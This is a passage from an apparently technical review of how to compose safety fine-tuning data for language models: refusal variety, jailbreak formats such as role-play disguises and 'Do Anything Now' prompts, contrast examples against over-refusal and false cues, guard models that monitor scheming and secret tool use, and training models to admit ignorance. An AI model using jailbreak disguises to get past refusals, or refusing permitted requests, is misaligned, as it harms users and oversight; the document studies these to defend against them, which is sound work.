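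On this account, an exact repeat of a prompt and response adds no information about the correct block. A new prompt that calls for a block the data have not covered can add up to H([Y] | Q) bits, which is all of the model's remaining uncertainty about the block. Li and colleagues conclude that variety should take priority over volume, and use this to explain why some earlier work succeeded with only 1,000 varied examples.

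The argument is convincing for exact repeats but weaker for real datasets. A reworded request isn't an exact repeat, and even a true repeat can change the model's weights, because one pass seldom teaches everything in an example. The explanation of the 1,000 examples also has a gap. If the blocks are helpful answers, harmful answers and refusals, three examples would cover them all. The team needs to cover the range of prompts, and the definition gives no way to divide that range into blocks. Li and colleagues take the training signal as given and describe their framework as mainly qualitative, with no prediction of how many examples a task needs.

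Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, count requirements instead. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends a standard theory of learning from random samples called "probably approximately correct" learning. Each requirement has a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of test cases, and a limit τ on the acceptable average loss. One requirement might be that the model comply with at most 2% of requests to track someone's phone. If T is the distribution of all the requirements that matter, the goal is a model h with a low value of

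P[(ℓ, D, τ) from T] ( E[x from D] ℓ(h, x) > τ )

This is the probability that the model violates a randomly chosen requirement. Very good results on one requirement cannot make up for failure on another. Adding 500 more phone-tracking examples increases the number of examples but not the number of requirements, which are separate quantities in the theory.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many new requirements a developer needs in order to check a finished model. In their simplest test, the developer draws requirements at random, tries several cases of each, and accepts the model only if it stays within every limit. Suppose the developer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a model that exceeds the limit by more than ten percentage points on over 5% of requirements. Their formula gives 120 requirements with 35 cases each, or 4,200 cases in total.

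This test is strict because a single failure in 35 cases exceeds the 2% limit and leads to rejection. A model that fails 1% of the time on every requirement would almost certainly be rejected, even though its failure rate is within the limit. Testing more cases per requirement would reduce this problem.

How many requirements a model must train on to satisfy unseen ones is a harder question, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave it open. They note that simple bounds exist if the number of possible models is finite. A model that violates a fraction ε of requirements satisfies n random ones with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is the missing-category formula again. If training could produce any of M models, the chance that at least one bad model satisfies all n is at most M(1 − ε)ⁿ. Keeping this below δ takes about

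n = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The small LoRA update described earlier has about 131,000 values for one weight matrix. At 16 bits each, even these allow about 2^2,100,000 different models. With ε and δ at 5%, the bound is about 29 million requirements. Models generalize from far fewer, so the bound doesn't help in choosing a mix.

The theory also assumes that the requirements are drawn independently from a distribution that represents what the developer wants. A long list of near-duplicates can omit important requirements, and the developer could not detect the omission from the mathematics.

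### A critical number of different cases

Theory doesn't supply a number, so Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) looked for one by experiment in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to apply rewriting rules to strings of letters. Given the rule "iss → art" and the string "mississippi", for example, the correct output is "martissippi". Every training set had one million examples, so more rules meant fewer examples of each.

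Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples of each rule, while models trained on 1,000 rules or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The change came sharply at around 400 rules. Because the total amount of data stayed the same, this is good evidence of a threshold in the number of different rules.

The rules also had to vary in kind. In another test, Zhang and colleagues used only rules with a regular structure, such as repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated patterns (abcabc) or mirrored patterns (abccba). Models trained on one of these families scored zero on less regular rules, and combining the first two families didn't help. Combining all three helped, but 500 rules were still too few.

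Their follow-up, *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), gives fuller results for variety in the strings themselves. The test strings contained the letters to be replaced between one and 20 times:

| Occurrences in each training string | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| Always 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
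| A mix of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

The percentages are accuracy on new rules. The model needed fewer rules when the strings were more varied, but with only 200 rules the added variety made no difference.

With 1,000 rules, accuracy also fell steeply when a few rules had most of the examples, while this unevenness hardly affected models trained on 10,000 rules or more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a rule with less than 0.1% of the examples is barely visible to the model. But 0.1% cannot be a general minimum, because models trained on 10,000 rules with evenly distributed examples succeeded when each rule had only 0.01%. It seems more likely that rare rules still help if there are enough of them.

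400 is a poor target for refusals because these models started with no knowledge of language, and each rule had exactly one right answer. A pretrained model already has some idea of what stalking is and why it is harmful. More varied instructions also helped when the same researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on a harder version of the task that added a simple cipher. But no comparable experiment has found a critical number of different refusals, and some of the gains from safety training came with far fewer than 400 examples.

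### Variety in format and disguise

The clearest evidence that variety matters for refusal concerns the form of the request. People often try to get past a model's refusals with jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request as a story, a role-play or a research project. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 examples that includes direct harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that resemble each kind. To write the disguised requests, the researchers collected about 5,700 kinds of trick from real chatbot conversations and combined two to seven of them in each request.

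They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus different parts of the dataset. The full mix had 50,000 examples of each type. The last column below shows results on "Do Anything Now" prompts. These are older jailbreaks from another source, and they typically ask the model to play a character without rules.

| Safety examples in the mix | Harmful compliance: direct | Disguised | "Do Anything Now" |
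|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Direct, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |

Training on direct requests gave the model little protection against disguised ones, and training on disguised requests left it complying with a fifth of direct ones. Too little refusal training overall cannot explain this, because each mix worked very well on the form of request it contained. The team could therefore collect tens of thousands of refusals and still miss a common form of request.

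Leaving harmless disguised requests out of the safety dataset raised compliance with "Do Anything Now" prompts from 16.0% to 44.3%, and raised refusals of harmless disguised requests from 2.8% to 54.8%. The harmless examples may have helped the model separate the harmful content from the disguise, much as contrasting examples strengthened the German habit in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues. Leaving out the harmless examples probably also made the dataset smaller, which could account for some of the difference.

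The number of examples also mattered. Adding just 2,000 safety examples produced a significant improvement, but *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports that raising the rate of satisfactory responses above 95% took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples. That rate combines harmful requests that the model did not fulfil with harmless ones that it did not refuse.

Training on some formats can make a model behave worse on others. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) examined harmful texts that break off partway, which prompt a model to continue them. After safety training on three categories of incomplete text, the model became more vulnerable to most of the categories it had not seen. It had probably learned to recognize surface patterns of the three categories rather than harmful continuations in general.

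A different training method gave the opposite result. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a network that relate the words in a text to one another. Trained on plain harmful requests alone, it rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks. Adding jailbreaks, some written by people and some generated by an optimization program, raised this only to 96.6%, and over-refusal stayed at about 10%. The method may strengthen a refusal mechanism that the model already has, which would leave less need for examples of each disguise. Because the method is not ordinary fine-tuning, this result doesn't show that the team can leave disguised requests out of its mix.

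### Variety in topic

The evidence for varied topics is weaker. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Egida from 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics. They combined the requests with 18 existing attack styles and two more that a language model generated, which gave 61,830 prompts. They grouped the topics into nine broad categories, using six for training and three for testing. They also split the attack styles between training and testing, so a model could not pass the test by recognizing a topic or attack style it had been trained on.

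The researchers trained four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families on preference pairs in which the model itself had written the unsafe response. Training on the full sets reduced harmful compliance on the unseen topics and styles by 10% to 30%. Three of the four models made most of their gains with the first 2,000 pairs, while Qwen 2.5 7B kept improving steadily with more data.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues varied the number of topic categories from one to six and the number of attack styles from one to 12, and compared the results at different dataset sizes. More variety lowered harmful compliance in some cases, but not significantly overall. The amount of data had a stronger effect. They conclude that variety helps with robustness but "is not fundamental".

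This is the best evidence against a general rule that variety matters more than volume, and it seems to conflict with the WildJailbreak results. One possible reason is that all four starting models had already been through safety training, so examples from a single topic might have been enough to strengthen an existing tendency to refuse. The WildJailbreak experiments started from a base model, which had no such tendency. Egida's topic categories were also broad. "Violent crimes" alone included terrorism, biological attacks and cruelty to animals, so a dataset with one category was still fairly varied.

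After training, harmful compliance differed only slightly between the three unseen topic categories but much more between attack styles. If the team has to choose, this is a reason to spend more effort on new forms of request than on new subjects. Subjects still deserve some attention, because Guan and colleagues found much weaker protection on cybercrime than on harmful requests in general.

### Wording and distance from the training examples

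Experiments rarely vary wording while holding everything else constant. Bianchi and colleagues came close, finding that training a model to refuse questions protected it less well against instructions on the same subjects. Another approach is to measure how far each test request is from the nearest training example, however the two differ.

In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse 47 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, showing each request about 34 times. They chose the 47 from crowded regions of the dataset so that many other requests would lie close by. They then tested the models on 2,999 other requests at a wide range of distances from the 47, collecting ten responses to each.

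To measure distance, they represented each request as a list of numbers taken from the original model's internal activity. If φ(x) is the list for test request x, its distance from the training set P is

z(x) = min ‖φ(x) − φ(q)‖ over all q in P

In all three models, refusal depended strongly on this distance, and the fine-tuning generalized mainly to nearby requests. A statistical comparison gave overwhelming evidence that the refusal rate changed with distance rather than staying constant. Neither a general loss of ability nor a habit of refusing everything can explain this pattern, because the models' scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most two percentage points and the models refused at most one in 30 harmless requests.

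The researchers also describe an idealized model in which each training example protects every request within a distance ε of it. Near-copies add little in this model because the areas they protect overlap almost completely. If all possible requests lie on a circle with a circumference of 1 and ε is 0.005, a hundred evenly spaced examples protect the whole circle, while a thousand examples packed into a stretch of length 0.01 protect only 2% of it.

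Real models may not have such a sharp boundary. Wang and colleagues also used only one random seed and one judge, and did not compare the 47 repeated requests with 1,600 different ones. Their measure of distance combines topic, wording and format, so a team cannot use it to decide which of these to vary. The team could still use it to find gaps in its training data, by calculating the distance from real user requests to its training examples and writing new examples where the distances are greatest.

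### Variety in setting and kind of failure

Nawal and colleagues taught refusal in text and tested it with tools, but they did not vary the number of settings in training, so the team can't use their results to determine how many settings it needs.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested variety more directly, although in a different kind of system. They trained guard models, which read another model's conversations and flag unsafe ones, on data that deliberately excluded seven kinds of failure. With the threshold set to flag 1% of safe conversations, a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar failures but an average of 38.8% of the excluded ones. It caught 82.7% of conversations in which an assistant tried to control the user, 2.8% of those in which it secretly used tools,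 and none of those in which it wrote insecure code.

The researchers then added the excluded kinds to the training data. For each kind of failure, they compared two ways of training on the other six and tested both on the seventh. In the first, they trained one guard model on all six kinds together. In the second, they trained six guard models, each on one kind, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. They needed the second setup to isolate the effect of variety, because one of the six kinds might closely resemble the seventh. If the single model did better, it had learned something from the combination that it could not have learned from any one kind.

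The single model did much better on secret tool use and on scheming, in which an assistant conceals harmful long-term plans. The two approaches performed about the same on most other kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues conclude that the benefit of variety is not robust. The comparison may slightly understate that benefit, because six models that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%, and flagging more conversations makes it easier for the group to catch failures. The result also might not apply to a model's own conduct, because recognizing a failure is a different task from avoiding one.

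The team can adapt this test to its own mix by leaving out one whole kind of harm or one whole format, training on the rest, and measuring refusal on the omitted part. A random split would be much less informative because it would put near-copies of the training requests in the test set.

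## Adding permitted requests to prevent over-refusal and false cues

A varied set of refusals can still teach a model the wrong rule. Suppose every training request that contains the word "kill" is refused. The model could learn to refuse requests for help hurting someone, or to refuse any request that contains "kill", because both rules fit the data. A format or tone can become a false cue in the same way, for instance if every role-play request in the data is an attack. Developers can prevent this by adding contrast examples, which are permitted requests that have the same word, format or tone and receive a helpful answer.

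### How a permitted request separates two rules

| Request | Correct response | "Refuse if it contains 'kill'" | "Refuse if it would help hurt someone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can I kill my neighbor? | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Which cleaning products would kill a coworker? | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| How do I bake sourdough bread? | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| How do I kill the weeds in my driveway? | Answer | Refuse | Answer |

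Both rules classify the first three requests correctly, and they would still do so if the dataset had a thousand more baking questions. The question about weeds is the first one that the word rule misclassifies.

A simple model shows what this does during training. Let k be 1 if a request contains "kill" and 0 otherwise, and let h be 1 if the request is harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of refusal is

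p = σ(b + u·k + v·h)

where σ again maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If y is 1 for a request to refuse and 0 for a request to answer, each training step adds η(y − p)k to u and η(y − p)h to v, where η is the step size. In the first three examples k always equals h, so u and v get identical updates and stay equal if they start at zero. With b = −3 and u = v = 4, the model refuses the harmful requests with a probability of 99.3% but also refuses the question about weeds with a probability of 73%. Training on that question lowers u and leaves v alone. If u falls to 0 and v rises to 8, the model still refuses the harmful requests 99.3% of the time, and it refuses the question about weeds only 5% of the time.

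The team needs several different contrast examples, because with only one, the rule "refuse if it contains 'kill' but not 'weeds'" fits all four requests. It also needs harmful requests that don't contain "kill", or the model may learn to refuse only when that word appears.

### Evidence that models learn the wording

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, planted a false cue. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, each with an explanation of why the request was dangerous. In each of five other versions, they added a stock refusal sentence to the explanations for requests containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. They then tested each model on 50 harmless requests for each word.

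When the refusals were attached to the word "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" requests that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. For "steal" it fell from 64% to 52%. The rates for other words mostly changed little, but the rate for "money" fell from 60% to 42% even when the refusals were attached to a different word. The drop for "kill", from 82% to 76%, is only about three requests out of 50, so it is weaker evidence than the drop for "shoot".

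Ordinary wording can cue a refusal, as alarming words can. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove only the harm. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about legally retrieving documents from a filing cabinet. They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything to refuse the original requests. To the training data they added either about 22,000 general instructions or 248 of the rewritten requests, all with helpful answers.

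| Permitted examples in training | Ordinary questions refused | Math problems refused | Difficult harmless look-alikes refused | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 general instructions | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched requests | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched requests reduced over-refusal far more than a much larger set of general instructions, but made the model somewhat less safe. When Xue and colleagues used looser paraphrases that dropped details and so matched the harmful requests less closely, refusal of ordinary questions rose from 21.1% to between 54.6% and 60.3%. The general instructions did surprisingly badly, though, given that the models Bianchi and colleagues trained on 20,000 such instructions still answered ordinary requests. The training setup may partly explain this. Xue and colleagues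 also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which is a crude measure.

Models that process images have the same problem. *Safety Mirage* (2025) describes how these models become overcautious because they associate individual words in the text of safety examples with refusal.

### Mixing hard attacks with harmless look-alikes

The format of a request can be as strong a cue as a word in it. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) started with 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and collected 64 responses to each from the model to be trained. Three automated judges voted on whether each response was harmful. A request's difficulty score was the proportion of its responses judged harmful.

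For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2,607 requests never produced a harmful response, so the model had nothing to learn from them. Five always produced one, which left no safe response to train on. The researchers paired each of the other 2,388 requests with one of the model's own safe responses and sorted them by difficulty. They trained one model on the hardest half, in which every request had produced a harmful response at least about 9% of the time, and another on a random half.

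They then repeated both runs, alternating each harmful request with a harmless one framed like an attack, such as a long role-play with an innocent purpose. The harmful examples and their order stayed the same.

| Training of the 8B model | Harmful compliance | Attack-shaped harmless requests refused (two test sets) | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5% | 22.4%, 20.2% | 4.5% |
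| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8%, 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6%, 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, mixed 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0%, 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random half, mixed 1:1 | 7.9% | 30.0%, 39.8% | 16.7% |

Without the harmless requests, the model had largely learned to refuse anything that looked like an attack. Fine-tuning itself was not the main cause, because training on the same number of plain harmless requests raised refusal of attack-like harmless requests by only 8 to 10 percentage points. Mixing in the harmless requests reduced this refusal rate from 74–84% to 30–51% across the two halves and test sets.

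After mixing, for the hardest half, the model complied with three more of every 100 disguised harmful requests and answered about 35 more of every 100 harmless requests with similar framing. A service that receives equal numbers of both gains about 12 useful answers for each additional harmful one. If attacks outnumber harmless role-plays by ten to one, the gain falls to about one. Mixing is therefore attractive for a creative writing service and much less so for one that mostly attracts attackers, though this also depends on how much damage a harmful answer can do.

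Mixing left two problems unsolved. The 8B model still refused harmless requests that resembled attacks more often than before training, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 52–72% of them, up from 14–22%. Almost all of the safety gain also disappeared on a second set of disguised attacks, where the 8B model's harmful compliance was 3.2% before training, 0.3% after training on the hardest half alone, and 2.9% after mixing. With the random half, it rose to 4.4%, worse than before training.

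Gupta, Shah and Zhang tested only the 1:1 ratio, so it is unclear whether another ratio would do better. The much larger mixes in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* kept both harmful compliance and over-refusal low, so about 1,200 harmless look-alikes may be too few.

### How far the benefit of matched pairs extends

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation but answer factual questions about politics. Training the model only on refusals of manipulative requests raised its refusal rate on such requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. The same training also raised its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, from 2% to 74%.

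The researchers then wrote pairs of requests on the same subject. In one pair, the permitted request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's refugee policy, and the forbidden one asks for an argument that its enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. Adding 4,986 permitted requests of this kind to a mix with 32,405 refusals reduced refusal of new permitted requests from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusal of their forbidden counterparts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

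These rates also bound the share of pairs in which the model responded correctly to both requests. If it refuses a fraction r of the forbidden requests and answers a fraction a of the permitted ones, that share is at least r + a − 1 and at most the smaller of r and a. The share was between 59% and 67% before the addition and between 84% and 88% afterwards, so the model became better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, not just more willing to answer.

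The improvement did not generalize far. In a related comparison, adding verified permitted requests lowered refusal of political look-alikes from 53.0% to 4.6% but left refusal on XSTest at 13.2%. To reduce that rate, López-Ávila and colleagues used 11,955 harmless requests of 18 types, including double meanings, figures of speech, historical questions and fiction. Contrast examples therefore need broad coverage too, because political pairs cannot be expected to stop a model from refusing harmless uses of "kill".

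### Accidental patterns from separate datasets

A team that checks each dataset separately may never notice a false cue. A coding dataset might use formal language, and a set of refusals might mention one brand of phone. Neither pattern looks wrong alone, but in the combined mix, formal language can become a signal for code and the brand a signal for refusal. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in Tülu 3, whose training data was released by its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). About 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" came from one coding dataset, and Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in response to elaborate wording alone. It also refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13 because the assistant refused to give technical details of that phone in a few training examples.

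A model can overgeneralize from very few examples. Only 220 of Tülu 3's 940,000 training prompts (0.02%) were about who made it, but the model sometimes said Ai2 had made other companies' models too.

Murray and colleagues built two tools for finding such patterns. SURF searches for prompts that trigger an unwanted behavior:

1. The user describes the behavior, such as refusing a harmless request.
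2. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features from a long list, such as "mentions finance" or "demands a yes-or-no answer".
3. The model under test responds, and a judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the behavior.
4. SURF saves the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature a weight equal to the total score of the saved prompts that contain it.
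5. The next round favors features with high weights, and the search continues for up to about 20 rounds.

SURF needs only the model's responses, so the researchers could use it on commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials but never to "Isn't 2+5=7?". In the search for needless refusals, all 75 final prompts for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 produced one. SURF deliberately looks for the worst cases, so this result doesn't mean these models refuse most harmless requests.

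TURF traces a failure back to the training data. A language model first lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every response, and TURF groups similar prompt features. Given a bad response, TURF identifies the features most responsible for the failure and finds the 1,000 closest response features in the training data. It then finds which features of the failing prompt appear most often in the corresponding training prompts. For the unwanted code, formal vocabulary appeared in 831 of the 1,000 matches. These counts show only a correlation and do not correct for features that are common throughout the data, so the researchers also retrained models to test the cause.

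Murray and colleagues chose a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that taught Tülu 3 to contradict mistaken users. About 250 asked questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the responses said that he did not. Tülu 3 then also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. They trained models on different numbers of these false claims and of true claims with correct answers. Removing false claims and adding true ones each reduced the wrongful denials, and every model still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts also lowered the background rate of denials, which shows that datasets can reinforce one another's side effects.

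Later preference training and reinforcement learning did not reliably remove these quirks, but strengthened some and weakened others. Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all showed the quirks. Preference data can also introduce problems. In *predictive data debugging*, a set of case studies from the interpretability company Goodfire, training on two open preference datasets improved general performance but made models less resistant to some harmful requests.

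### Adding reasons to refusals

Another way to weaken false cues is to change the refusals. *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 15 pretrained models on 1,800 general instructions and 200 harmful requests paired with standard refusals. In a second version of the data, each refusal followed a short rationale about the request, written by either the model or GPT-4. The number and share of safety examples stayed the same.

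With GPT-4's rationales, all 15 models refused fewer of XSTest's safe prompts. The average refusal rate on these prompts fell from 26% to 9%, and Llama-2-70B's fell from 36% to 4%. Average compliance with XSTest's harmful prompts rose slightly, from 3.2% to 4.2%. The models' own rationales also helped, but usually less.

Si and colleagues then varied how many of the 200 safety examples had a rationale, from none to all in steps of 10%. Over-refusal in Llama-2-7B fell as the proportion rose, with no sign that a few rationales were enough. When asked about killing a Python process, the model trained with rationales in half of the examples advised against it and then tried to help, while the model trained with rationales in all of them first identified the question as an ordinary programming matter.

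A rationale also moves the refusal later in the response, which could explain part of the benefit. Kim and Kim separated the two effects. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts when its training responses began with a refusal followed by reasons, 60% when the refusal came at the end, and 71% when the responses gave only reasons. Reasons that named the specific danger raised the rate to 80%. Beginning the reasons-only responses with "Thank you for asking!" lowered it from 71% to 44%. A fixed opening that appears only in safety examples can apparently cause over-refusal even if it contains no refusal.

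### Choosing and checking contrast examples

These results suggest a procedure for the team with 20,000 ordinary examples and 500 refusals:

1. **Look for suspicious features in the whole mix.** If 38 of the 40 requests that mention invoices end in refusal, compared with 2.4% of the mix as a whole, "invoice" is a likely false cue. The team should check formats, tone, length and response openings as well as words.
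2. **Write the closest permitted request.** Starting from a harmful request, the team removes the harm and keeps as much of the subject, wording and format as possible. A person should confirm that the result really is permitted. For each suspicious feature, the team also adds harmful requests that lack it.
3. **Cover several kinds of look-alike.** These should include double meanings, fiction, professional questions and harmless role-plays, since pairs on one subject may not help with another.
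4. **Check the answers.** The model can write them itself, but it may refuse some harmless requests. Gupta, Shah and Zhang sampled four responses per request and kept one that was not a refusal, which gave them a usable answer for 91% of requests. A partial or evasive answer would teach the wrong lesson.
5. **Set aside whole pairs and whole types for testing.** New pairs of a familiar type test near generalization, and a type left out of training, such as fiction, tests far generalization.
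6. **Compare several amounts.** The studies used ratios from one contrast example per refusal to about one per six, and none established the best. The team could try 80, 250 and 500 with several seeds each, since changing the seed alone moved López-Ávila and colleagues' XSTest results by up to eight percentage points.
7. **Search the trained model for new false cues.** If the team finds one, it can remove or balance the examples it suspects and retrain. It should run the search with the instructions the model will have in actual use, because Murray and colleagues found that Anthropic's published system prompts suppressed many of the quirks in its Claude models.

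## Training models to admit ignorance and to contradict users

A refusal that suits one model usually suits another, because a request for help with stalking someone is harmful whatever the model knows. Examples of honesty are different. The right response depends on what the particular model knows, meaning which answers it reliably gives to a plain question. The same training example can therefore teach honesty to one model and something else to another:

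| Training response to "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?" | A model that knows | A model that doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "Jørn Utzon" | Learns to state what it knows | Learns to produce a plausible name regardless |
| "I don't know" | Learns false modesty | Learns to admit ignorance |

Honesty also differs from accuracy. A model that has learned the wrong year for a battle is inaccurate, but not dishonest, when it gives that year. A model is dishonest if it gives the right year but switches when the user suggests another. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured honesty and accuracy separately and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

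### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, built their training data around the model they were going to train:

1. The original model answers every question in a dataset with known answers.
2. The researchers put the questions it answers correctly into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
3. They write out each question with its correct answer, followed by a fixed question about whether the model is sure. The response is "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
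4. They fine-tune the model on both sets, calculating the loss only on the answers and the statements of certainty.

The share of "unsure" examples here depends on how much the model knows. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly gets 20% "unsure" examples, and one that answers 30% correctly gets 70%. A team that reused the dataset for a new model would mislabel many questions.

Lucky guesses are a weakness of this test. Suppose a model knows 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets another 15% right by chance, so 27% of the "sure" examples would be guesses. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tried asking each question ten times and measuring how much the answers varied:

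u = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the frequency of each distinct answer. If all ten answers agree, u is 0, and if they split evenly between two, u is 0.69. The researchers labeled the most uncertain half of the questions "unsure", which generally gave better results than comparing a single answer with the correct one. This method can still miss an error that the model repeats every time.

To test generalization, they trained on half of the topics in a dataset and tested on the other half. They ranked the model's answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is high when correct answers come before wrong ones. If a model gives three correct answers and two wrong ones, the order right, right, wrong, right, wrong scores 92%, while putting both wrong answers first scores 48%. The results on unseen topics were as follows, for one dataset of factual questions (ParaRel) and one of exam questions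 (MMLU):

| Model | ParaRel, ordinary fine-tuning | ParaRel, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary fine-tuning | MMLU, R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| LLaMA-7B | 78.1% | 74.6% | 66.4% | 68.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 64.1% | 77.3% | 67.4% | 77.4% |

R-Tuning won all six comparisons on familiar topics but only four of six on unseen ones, and the large gains were all in the biggest model. When the researchers trained on five datasets together, R-Tuning also did better on a sixth that they had left out. They concluded that admitting uncertainty is a general skill that transfers between tasks. However, they always asked the model in the test whether it was sure, so their results don't show whether it would express doubt without being asked.

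### What unfamiliar questions teach

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) suggest why the sorting matters. They call a question unfamiliar if answering it takes knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. The model has trouble learning the individual answers to such questions, but it can still lower its loss by learning which responses usually go with them.

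Suppose the training data contain n unfamiliar questions, and response y appears n_y times. If the model gives y the same probability P(y) for all of them, its total loss is

−Σ n_y ln P(y)

which is lowest when P(y) = n_y/n. With 100 unfamiliar questions, of which 60 have the response "I don't know" and 40 each have a different name, the best blind guess is "I don't know" with a probability of 60%. Kang and colleagues' hypothesis is that the model falls back on this guess when it meets unfamiliar questions later. It would then admit ignorance about 60% of the time and invent a name the other 40%.

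Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In the first copy's training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, they were always B or C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, while the second's approached an even split between B and C.

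Kang and colleagues' experiment with trivia questions is more useful for choosing a mix of training data. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that response more often instead. When the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" responses without regard to familiarity, the model's use of that response no longer depended on whether the question was familiar.

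For example, a set of 1,000 training questions might include 400 that the model can't answer. A developer could attach "I don't know" to exactly those 400, or to 400 chosen at random, about 240 of which the model can answer. "I don't know" makes up 40% of the answers in both cases, but only the first set teaches the model to say it when it can't answer the question.

If this account is right, the team with 20,000 ordinary examples could add 500 admissions of ignorance and see little benefit. Suppose 1,500 of the ordinary examples supply facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Admissions would then make up a quarter of the responses to unfamiliar questions. The team would need 13,500 admissions to raise that proportion to 90%, but could reach 100% by rewriting the 1,500 answers as admissions. The calculation is idealized, and the experiments behind it used one small model and short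 answers.

The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also earned −3, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions, and when it earned 0, the model abstained. If a correct answer earns a, a wrong one costs b, and abstaining earns nothing, an answer with probability p of being right is worth giving when

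pa − (1 − p)b > 0, or p > b/(a + b)

With a = 2 and b = 3, the model should answer only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining.

Reward models can also hallucinate. When all the unfamiliar statements in a reward model's training data were true, it also scored unfamiliar false statements as true. Kang and colleagues found that training a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar claims led to more factual biographies and plot summaries.

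### How far admissions of ignorance generalize

Later work still tests the model before training it. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), for example, defines known questions as those the initial model answers correctly. But according to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), fine-tuning of this kind can leave a model abstaining too often or still inventing answers.

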